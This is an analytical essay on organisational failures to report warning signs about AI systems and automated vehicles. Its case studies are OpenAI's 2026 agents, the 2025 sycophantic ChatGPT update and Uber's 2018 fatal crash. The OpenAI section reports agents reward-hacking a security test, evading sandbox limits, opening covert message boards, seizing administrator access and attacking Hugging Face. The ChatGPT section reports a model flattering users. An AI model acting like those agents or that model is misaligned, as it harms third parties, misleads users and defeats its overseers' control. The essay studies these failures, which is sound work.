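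"Anxiety about AI" can also mean fear of losing one's job to it, which doesn't require believing that AI is dangerous. Job fear could discourage reports, as in the earlier survey of employees in the United States and Italy, where under-reporting of accidents rose with job insecurity. It could also encourage them, because an engineer who expects an agent to take over their work benefits from showing that it makes mistakes. A questionnaire that asked only "Does AI make you anxious?" would group a person worried about losing their job with the overwhelmed engineer, so any link between anxiety and failure to report would be hard to interpret.

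### Trust and tolerance of errors

The question for dismissive staff is how they react when a system they consider harmless gets something wrong. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) describes a University at Buffalo experiment by Sanjukta Das Smith, Laura Amo and Victoria Gonzalez. The researchers gave more than 300 working adults scenarios in which the participants relied on an AI to make decisions at work. They randomly chose some participants to read that the AI was highly competent and gave the others a neutral description, then told each participant that the AI had made no errors, minor errors or major errors.

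People tended to forgive small errors, especially when they had read that the AI was competent. After a major error their trust collapsed, and the favourable description no longer helped. If the same holds for reporting, attitudes should matter most for minor failures and least for obvious disasters. The engineer's log records a minor failure, since the agent finished its job and no customer data changed. A company would also want to hear about this kind of event before something worse happens.

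However, the experiment measured trust and tolerance, which don't determine whether someone reports an error. A person can forgive an error and still file a ticket, or lose all trust in a tool and stop using it without telling anyone.

Believing that an AI is competent is also different from believing that AI risk is hype. A concerned engineer may be worried because the AI is so capable. Some people dismiss the risk because they think the systems work well and are under control. They resemble the participants who read the favourable description, and might forgive a forbidden tool call as a rare slip. Others dismiss it because they think the systems are too stupid to be dangerous. They expect frequent errors, so another one would hardly surprise them. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about the first group of dismissive engineers but little about the second.

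Gonzalez suggests teaching employees how AI works and why it sometimes makes mistakes, so that they keep trusting it after an error. This may be good advice for a company that wants its staff to keep using a tool, but it could also reduce reporting, because staff who have learned to expect mistakes may see less reason to mention them.

Trust can also stop people from noticing an error. *Over-reliance on automation* means checking a machine less than one should, often because it has worked well so far. An engineer who has read 200 uneventful logs may start to skim them. If this halves the dismissive engineer's chance of noticing the failure, a written trigger raises their chance of reporting to 16%, instead of the 32% in the original table. A rule about forbidden tool calls can't help if nobody reads the log properly, but software could search the logs for such calls and automatically send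 them to someone.

### Less outrage at a machine

People may also react less strongly to a harm because a machine caused it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In one, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its selection process gave women's applications lower ratings. Half read that a human resources specialist had rated the applications, and half that an algorithm had.

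On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 toward the human and 61 toward the algorithm (*d* = 0.42). The researchers had planned for 240 participants but recruited about 560 more after finding no significant difference. Adding participants after seeing the results can make a chance difference look real, but this one remained significant after a correction for that, and five further experiments found the same pattern. Their effects ranged from 0.80 among 122 people to 0.26 among 1,503 people in the United Kingdom. The UK figure is probably the best estimate of the effect's size, because that sample was by far the largest and resembled the general population.

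Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to motive. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the human, and once the researchers accounted for this, no significant difference in outrage remained. In another of the studies, the same discrimination by an algorithm made people angrier when its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices, which made the programmers' motives look bad.

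An engineer's view of AI could affect outrage in the same way. An engineer who suspects that the agent called the forbidden tool to get around the restriction may see something like a motive and find the log disturbing, while one who thinks it's nonsense to talk about motives in software will see a tool call with the wrong permissions. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't compare people by their beliefs about AI risk.

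Engineers routinely report broken software without feeling outraged, and reporting a machine may even be easier than reporting a colleague. Anger should matter more once a manager has ignored the first report and someone has to decide whether to raise it again. Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. If staff think nobody is at fault for a failure, they may also think there is nobody to report it to.

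Participants in this experiment and the Buffalo one didn't have to discover the AI's failures themselves. An outside audit had already found the discrimination in this one, and the Buffalo researchers told people how serious the AI's errors were. Staff who work with AI have to recognise failures on their own, so the experiments may understate how much a dismissive attitude matters.

Technical knowledge does not seem to make people angrier at machines. Bigman and colleagues repeated their test with more than 150 technology workers in Norway, and even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination than by a person's. A company therefore can't count on its engineers to be angrier than the public when one of its systems treats people unfairly.

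## OpenAI's agents in May to July 2026: signs staff saw and leaders did not hear of

In May 2026, OpenAI was training new AI agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside. OpenAI gave the agents access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, so that they could install software. OpenAI wanted most of them to work alone and without the internet, but they left files in the store as messages for one another and found ways to reach the internet through it. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on what followed.

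In July OpenAI ran agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on the hard ones looked for ways to cheat. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

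OpenAI staff had seen parts of this weeks earlier, but the leaders who needed to know did not hear of it. Nearly all public information about these staff comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI, but the agreed scope excluded the company's own investigation, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### Late May: a team sees the message board

The messages began about two weeks before the first sighting OpenAI has disclosed. On May 12 an agent lacked a file it needed for its task and wrote a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of disallowed internet access.

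OpenAI hasn't disclosed which team this was, what its members thought of the messages or whether they told anyone. The team completed the first of the five steps by noticing the messages, but the information didn't reach the leaders who handled the July incident. The team may have thought the board was unremarkable, or assumed that whoever ran Artifactory would deal with it. It may also have reported the board promptly to a manager who did nothing, in which case all five steps succeeded and the failure came afterwards.

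The agents' internet access was easier to judge than their board. The agents wrote their first messages on the board with a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing software, and they did not need to exploit any flaw. The board was therefore like the strange note an agent leaves for itself, which no written standard covers. Internet access was more like the call to a forbidden tool, because OpenAI had disallowed it. But an observer still had to know the settings of that particular run, since OpenAI let some runs use the internet.

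Because these agents were in training, the failure could get worse if nobody fixed it, unlike most ordinary software bugs. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many approaches to a task, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely next time. While OpenAI was training the model that led the attack, agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind that model.

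A report in late May could therefore have led OpenAI to close a hole in Artifactory and pause the training before the model learned more of this behaviour. It is unclear how much that would have helped. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of other training, in which agents learned to collaborate through an official tool, so closing one message board might not have ended it.

### June 27: on-call staff let the test continue

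A month later, on June 27, the first sign was a security tool's alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Most of the five steps cannot have been the obstacle. The responders had seen the activity, dealing with alerts was their job, and they gave advice, so they evidently told someone. That leaves their judgement of how serious the activity was. They had to judge whether to stop the run and whether leaders should hear that agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages. A responder could reasonably decide to let the run continue but still tell leaders about the messages. OpenAI's account mentions only the question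 of whether to stop the run.

The responders probably knew less than a reader of the report knows now. On the evening of June 26, agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory, which let them create accounts and change how the store worked, but OpenAI's account suggests that responders first found signs of this on July 5. The alert could also have seemed harmless, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, and one probing a network during the test could appear to be following instructions. A responder had to know what the test allowed to see the problem.

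On June 29 agents ran their first add-on in Artifactory, which gave them lasting control of it. They did not extract any secrets from Hugging Face's servers until July 11, so staff at OpenAI had 12 days to act. Stopping the June run would probably not have been enough, because many other runs used the same login. Passing on the information might have helped more, because OpenAI repaired Artifactory eight days later, and people who knew about the message board might have repaired it differently.

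### July 5: a repair without the full story

Late on July 4, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. During the recovery on July 5, responders noticed other unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator access. They took Artifactory offline and cancelled the agents' logins. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access and reported the flaw to the company that makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

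This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a break-in. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed, and did not recognize the significance of agents communicating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, the rebuild cleared the board only as a side effect.

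The rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. Agents reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 47 hours later, and that afternoon they started a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names. OpenAI points out that these agents ran on the model it had trained while the first board existed. Someone who knew about that board would have had reason to ask whether the model had learned to make another.

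The leaders failed at the noticing step because they lacked information that colleagues had. Dismissing AI risk cannot explain why they overlooked a message board they had never heard of, since even a leader with the gravest fears about AI would have lacked the same information. They may even have had the evidence, because OpenAI preserved the old store's contents and the messages were files in it. Still, their beliefs could have affected how they weighed what they did know, which was that the company's own test environment had been compromised at the administrator level. A more worried leader might have kept the tests off for longer for that reason alone.

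### July 19: the alert that led to the discovery

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, though the evidence was not subtle. One agent that found the new board wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its reasoning. But METR reports that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Its investigators later received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

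The engineer in the invented example had a single log to read. When there are tens of thousands, people will never read most of them, and someone who happens to see something odd may be the only one who does. That makes it more important that they report it. OpenAI had software that checks agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on these tests.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems, and they kept gaining access for more than four hours after the alert. In total they read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool.

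On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the company had taken a week to learn of the breach.

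If people at OpenAI had shared what they knew, the conversation on July 17 might have gone differently. In May, agents had already used Hugging Face logins they found exposed on the internet, first to search for a file and later to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July attack and doesn't indicate that any employee saw it at the time. But someone who had followed up the disallowed internet access in late May could have discovered it, and would then have had a reason to suspect OpenAI's agents as soon as Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

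OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The late-May team saw the first message board about six weeks before the breach.

### "Could" and "should"

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should have". The first wording allows that staff acted reasonably on the information they had, while the second concedes a fault. The post also attributes the incident partly to weaknesses in how the company responded to early warning signs and escalated them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini both quoted the "could have" wording, although Axios itself wrote that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several signs.

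Both sentences mention hindsight, which is a fair defence for June 27. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its on-call staff handled that month. If they had looked into fifty port sweeps and all but this one were harmless, their advice was easier to justify than it looks now. Hindsight is a weaker defence for late May, because the disallowed internet access broke OpenAI's own restriction, and staff could recognise that without knowing what would happen in July.

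### Why the signs went no further

The blog post quotes the agents' reasoning at length, but neither of OpenAI's accounts quotes an employee's, so outsiders can't tell from them what the late-May team or the on-call staff believed about AI risk. Any notes the responders made on June 27 would help, because what they wrote would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | What the notes would probably contain |
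|---|---|
| Staff dismissed the behaviour | A remark that agents leaving messages is harmless or funny, with no follow-up |
| Staff had got used to models cheating | A comparison with earlier tricks that came to nothing |
| No rule covered the case | Uncertainty about whether to tell anyone, or about who should decide |
| Security and alignment staff looked for different things | Careful detail about the network, and nothing on why separate agents were cooperating |
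| Deadlines | A mention of what stopping the run would delay |

The simplest explanation is that nobody thought the signs were serious, and the advice to let the run continue fits that. But someone concerned about AI risk could have given the same advice with limited information, so it doesn't show that the person who gave it thought the risk was hype.

Silence alone would also be poor evidence of a dismissive attitude. Suppose the late-May team was equally likely to be dismissive, overwhelmed or concerned, and that it told nobody. In the invented figures for the three engineers, the dismissive engineer reports 9% of the failures they notice, the overwhelmed one 11% and the concerned one 40%. At those rates, the team's silence would raise the chance that it was dismissive only from 33% to 38%, and there would still be a 25% chance that it was concerned.

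An overwhelmed team would have looked much the same from outside as one whose attitudes toward AI risk kept it from reporting. OpenAI's account gives no sign that staff despaired or feared punishment. The company did dismiss three safety staff in October, but that was too late to have kept anyone from speaking up in June.

Normalisation of deviance has somewhat more support. The agents were *reward hacking*, or earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. OpenAI calls this a common problem in training and evaluations and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. It adds that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, so the boundary is hard to draw. People who routinely patch such tricks could easily have treated the message board as another one. The July 5 response partly resembles NASA's use of putty, in that engineers both times repaired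 the part that had failed and carried on.

But people can't get used to behaviour they haven't seen. OpenAI learned only after the attack, when it reviewed its records, that probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had been increasing. Staff may have grown used to milder cheating, which mostly consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. If so, they could have treated the message board as more of the same, even though they had never seen anything like it.

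The lack of a clear rule is the explanation closest to what OpenAI has written. OpenAI acknowledges that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and it has since begun to specify which behaviours staff must escalate. A rule covering communication between separate agents would have mattered most on June 27, when responders had identified the message board and had to decide what to do about it. It would also have helped in late May if the team had known about it.

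Writing a rule after an accident doesn't prove that its absence caused the accident, though, and a company can admit a gap in procedure more easily than carelessness or haste. OpenAI also had good reason to choose its words carefully. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in the week the accounts came out, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

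The most convincing explanation for July 5 is that security and alignment staff look for different things. A security responder wants to know how an intruder got in, what it reached and how to shut it out. An alignment researcher, who studies whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended, would ask why agents with separate tasks were helping each other and whether training had rewarded them for it. All the staff actions OpenAI has described from July 5 and 6 address the security questions. The engineer who files a ticket for "wrong permission on database tool" likewise makes an accurate report to people who can fix only part of the problem.

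This explanation could hold even at a company full of concerned people, if each of them saw one piece and considered it dealt with. But it explains little about late May, because the team that saw the message board could have been a security team, an alignment team or neither.

Deadline pressure is the explanation with the least evidence. The copper miners who felt more pressure to produce reported fewer of their accidents, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests within two days of the incident. That could mean OpenAI was in a hurry, or only that the people in charge believed they had fixed the fault. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that led the attack, so no product launch depended on that model passing.

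Stopping the run on June 27 would probably have disrupted OpenAI's work far less than the later stoppages did. OpenAI halted all training and use of the model on July 25 and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI published its accounts in late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

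## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: testers' doubts against good metrics

OpenAI's leaders dealt with the July 2026 incident without information that some of their staff had. Fifteen months earlier, the company heard its testers' doubts about a model and launched it anyway. The model was an update to GPT-4o, then the default in ChatGPT, and it was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote some.

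*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fullest account of the update. The company released the update on April 24 and 25 and could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The flattery came partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had added to the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. People tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

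### What the testers reported

Before a launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions ("offline evaluations") and checked it for safety. It also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. Experienced model designers talked to the model themselves, which staff called a "vibe check".

The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts alone, but launched it because of the users' reactions. A week later, OpenAI described the decision as "the wrong call".

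Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, give a more specific account. Staff called the new version HH. Users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

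OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion was separate from the formal testing. But it matters which version reached the people who approved the launch. They could do almost nothing with "slightly off", while "it praises everything" describes a fault that OpenAI's written standard for model behaviour, the Model Spec, tells models to avoid. Either the specific complaint was lost before it reached them, or they heard it and discounted a clear warning.

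Either way, the testers completed all five steps between seeing a failure and reporting it. Nobody has published what the testers believed about AI risk. Those beliefs may have had little effect on whether they reported the failure, because their job was to give an opinion of the model.

The weak point was how the report was handled, which the invented figures for the three engineers leave out. The concerned engineer had a 32% chance of reporting the log. If the recipient acts on one in five such reports, the chance that anything changes is about 6%.

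### Why an impression loses to a number

Sycophancy is harder to demonstrate than a call to a forbidden tool, which leaves a log entry that anyone can check. A model can reasonably praise one user's business plan, so a tester notices the failure only as an impression, built up over many conversations, that it praises nearly every plan. Describing the problem as one of tone also makes it sound like a matter of taste.

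The downside of a delay, however, was easy to see. Engineers had built many candidate versions to improve the model's science, coding and intuition, and HH had performed best in the A/B test. The share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Nobody had a comparable figure for harm, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

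The A/B test would probably have missed serious harm to a small number of people even if they had complained. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but it gives a sense of scale. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, 0.07% is 70 people. If a worse version doubled that to 140, and all 70 additional people switched from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. Some of them would more likely have given the model a thumbs-up, which would make the drop even smaller.

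Sycophancy was measurable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, while OpenAI had none in its launch process. The testers could also have measured it roughly themselves. Suppose they had given HH and the previous version 50 bad business ideas each, and HH had praised 30 while the older model praised 15. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. That test might have taken an afternoon, and it would have given the people approving the launch a number to weigh against the A/B results.

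### What the people deciding may have believed

A decision-maker who expects only ordinary bugs has little reason to delay a launch because testers feel vaguely uneasy. The decision-maker's attitude may therefore matter more than the tester's. In the next table, again with invented numbers, testers feel uneasy about 80% of updates that have a serious behaviour problem and 30% of updates that don't. One decision-maker initially thinks that 5% of updates have such a problem, and a more dismissive one thinks that 1% do. Both then hear that the testers are uneasy and the metrics look good.

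| What the decision-maker believes about the metrics | Chance of a serious problem, starting from 5% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| They can't detect this kind of problem | 12% | 3% |
| They look good for 10% of faulty updates and 90% of sound ones | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| They look good for 90% of faulty updates and 60% of sound ones, because users like flattery | 17% | 4% |

A decision-maker who starts out dismissive arrives at an estimate of 3% instead of 12%. One who starts at 5% but trusts the metrics to catch the problem arrives at an even lower estimate, 1.5%. With these numbers, a mistaken belief about what a test measures lowers the estimate more than a low opinion of AI risk does.

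The last row is probably closest to what happened in April. If users like flattery, a popular update is more likely to be flattering. Good A/B results should therefore have made OpenAI more worried about the testers' unease, but it treated the results as a reason to set that unease aside.

Nobody has published what the people who approved HH thought about AI risk, so there's no basis for calling them dismissive of it. OpenAI wrote that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Concern about AI risk helps only if the failure resembles something the person is concerned about, so someone very worried about AI-designed bioweapons could still regard excessive praise as a question of style.

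OpenAI also had a reasonable case for releasing the update. Testers probably have some complaint about most updates, and OpenAI had released five major ones since May 2024, each made up of many smaller changes. A company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little, and an update is easier to undo than a rocket launch. But OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers' doubts turned out to be groundless, so outsiders can't judge how much weight those doubts deserved.

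A 12% chance of a bad launch could justify a delay even though the update would probably have been fine, because the size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. Suppose a week's delay would have been enough to find any problem. At 12%, the delay is worth it if a bad launch would do more than about eight times as much harm as the delay. At 1.5%, a bad launch would have to do about 65 times as much. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the eightfold threshold seems easy to meet.

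### The version that OpenAI restored

Rolling back the update also achieved less than it seemed to. OpenAI returned to a late-March version that staff called GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

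This looks like normalisation of deviance. HH was noticeably worse than GG, but GG had already become the standard for comparison. Neither OpenAI nor the New York Times describes testers objecting to GG before its release. The testers may have raised no concerns about it, or nobody may have asked them.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only about five days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and heeding the testers' warning would have prevented few of them. Asking whether the previous version had the same fault might have prevented more.

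There had been other warning signs in March. Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails and asked colleagues to look into them. That month, OpenAI researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions.

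This time the staff had data from a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at the company still thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team. OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion for months. The doubts had some merit, since people may use a chatbot more because they are already lonely. But a reminder to take a break would have been a small change, and OpenAI later added one.

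The researchers' hesitation fits Sherf and colleagues' findings on perceived impact. It also suggests that concerned staff could speak up less over time if the people who receive their reports are dismissive.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less, but restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after they protested. By the time OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had also found the model's potential for harm hard to contain.

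In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). Those records could show whether the people who approved HH had seen the Slack channel. Eight states sued in October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat the sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. No court has ruled on these claims, and OpenAI points to its safeguards.

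### Whether the promised changes held

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to tell users about small updates.

OpenAI introduced the sycophancy tests within months. According to the GPT-5 documentation quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the main model did nearly three times better than GPT-4o on fixed test messages. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added more tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

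Testers' impressions are still useful when scores improve. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that a model instructed not to flatter might learn to avoid flattery only "when it'll be obvious". Such a model could do well on the new tests, and an experienced tester might be the first to sense that something was still wrong.

It is much harder to tell whether a tester's doubt can now stop a launch. The clearest evidence would be an update that OpenAI held back because it felt wrong to testers, despite good metrics, but no such case appears to be public. Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives later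 put a release schedule ahead of staff warnings about security.

In a later case, a staff member's impression got more attention, though only after a launch. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. OpenAI didn't find the increase especially alarming, and goblins became even more common in the answers of GPT-5.4 a few months later.

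## Uber in 2018 and Microsoft in 2023–24: two employees who kept reporting

Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, had figures, while OpenAI's testers had little more than an impression to set against good A/B results. On March 13, 2018, he sent an 890-word email to the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers, according to The Information, which published it that December. Five days after he sent it, one of the unit's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

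### What Miller reported

Miller wrote that the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles, and that one was damaged nearly every other day in February. Backup drivers, who sat behind the wheel in case the software failed, had to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Verge Today (2018) adds that near misses happened as often as every 100 miles. Miller blamed both the software and the drivers, some of whom he thought Uber had not properly vetted or trained.

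Miller had already tried to get one incident investigated. In November 2017 a car nearly caused a crash, and its driver reported it. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber warned over self-driving vehicles colliding every 15,000 miles* (2018), Uber ignored both that report and Miller's request for an investigation, and staff analysed the logs only two weeks later. Packt reports that someone told Miller "incidents like that happen all of the time". His email also described a car that drove several metres along a sidewalk, and a collision avoided only because a driver in the next lane swerved.

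The executives reportedly never answered the email. Gizmodo reports that Miller's superior told him the team would review the issue. Miller left for another job three days after sending the email. The Information confirmed his claims with 15 former and five current employees, so quite a few other people knew about the problems. Nobody has published how many of them had reported anything.

### How collisions became routine

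In late 2017 Uber boasted of driving 84,000 miles a week in autonomous mode. Employees recall leaders telling them to "crush miles", according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). At that mileage, Miller's figures would mean five or six collisions, up to 840 near misses, and between 28,000 and 84,000 driver takeovers a week.

Uber therefore had many reports. When a driver took over, a tablet in the car showed two icons for ten seconds, one for reporting a potentially hazardous situation and one for reporting odd behaviour by the software. Analysts then reviewed the flagged incidents. But nobody could investigate each of 28,000 takeovers a week, so normalisation of deviance could set in even though drivers were reporting problems.

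Uber's software could not anticipate that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might be about to cross. Drivers met such pedestrians routinely and Uber trained them for it, so this fault could start to look like part of the driver's job. The car seemed to work as long as a driver was there to brake.

Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the fatal crash, or about two a month. That is far fewer than Miller's figure for February alone. The records exclude collisions that happened while a person was driving, which may explain much of the difference, since Miller blamed drivers as well as software. In 33 of the 37 cases, another vehicle hit the Uber car, so a manager who looked only at the records could reasonably think other motorists were the main problem. However, a test car that brakes unexpectedly can also cause another driver to hit it.

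Miller had worked under a different standard at Google, where, according to FleetOwner, he managed test operations for the self-driving car project before it became Waymo. He wrote in his email that if a Waymo car had driven on a sidewalk, he would not have been surprised to see the whole fleet grounded for weeks. That was his opinion, but Google had reacted strongly to a safety problem before. In 2013 it let employees commute in its test cars, found them typing on their phones and sleeping at highway speed, and ended the experiment within weeks.

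He also had a comparison inside Uber, because he worked on its self-driving trucks and thought their safety procedures were relatively good. Both comparisons came from seeing people test vehicles more carefully and did not require any view about where AI was heading.

Some colleagues were worried too. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the backup drivers, told Wired that everyone in his group was "very uneasy" when Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one. An analyst who reviewed incidents recalls a work friend texting him after the crash, "It finally happened. We finally killed someone." The friend had apparently expected a death, so people can evidently get used to collisions without believing they are harmless.

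Uber had also given its drivers a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes. On his first day alone in a car, a driver in Pittsburgh named Adam Caplinger took a photo at a red light and reported himself for it. Managers checked the video, found that he had kept typing after the car moved off, and fired him, saying they had to set an example. The ban on phones was sensible, and typing in a moving car was a serious violation, but other drivers could easily conclude that they might lose their jobs if they reported their own mistakes.

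### What the safety board found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the probable cause was the backup driver's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a failure to guard against over-reliance on automation, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". It listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight as further factors.

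The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager, but lacked experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber told the board that having one person in each car instead of two let it put more cars on the road, and that a new tablet had simplified the work. The board concluded that removing the second person had taken away a safeguard and given the remaining driver more to do.

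These findings support much, though not all, of what Miller wrote. He had complained about poor training, but the board ruled out the driver's experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. She had completed her training, and Uber had rewarded her performance a few months earlier. Miller was right that the programme was dangerous, but he did not foresee exactly how it would fail.

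After the crash, Uber adopted measures close to several of his proposals.

| What Miller wanted | What Uber did after the crash |
|---|---|
| Two people in every car | Put a second person back in each car |
| A fleet up to 85% smaller | Confined tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph |
| Better-trained backup drivers | Required at least 30 hours of instruction, a written test and a driving test |
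| Authority for anyone on the project to ground the fleet | Let any employee report a concern and request a suspension of testing |

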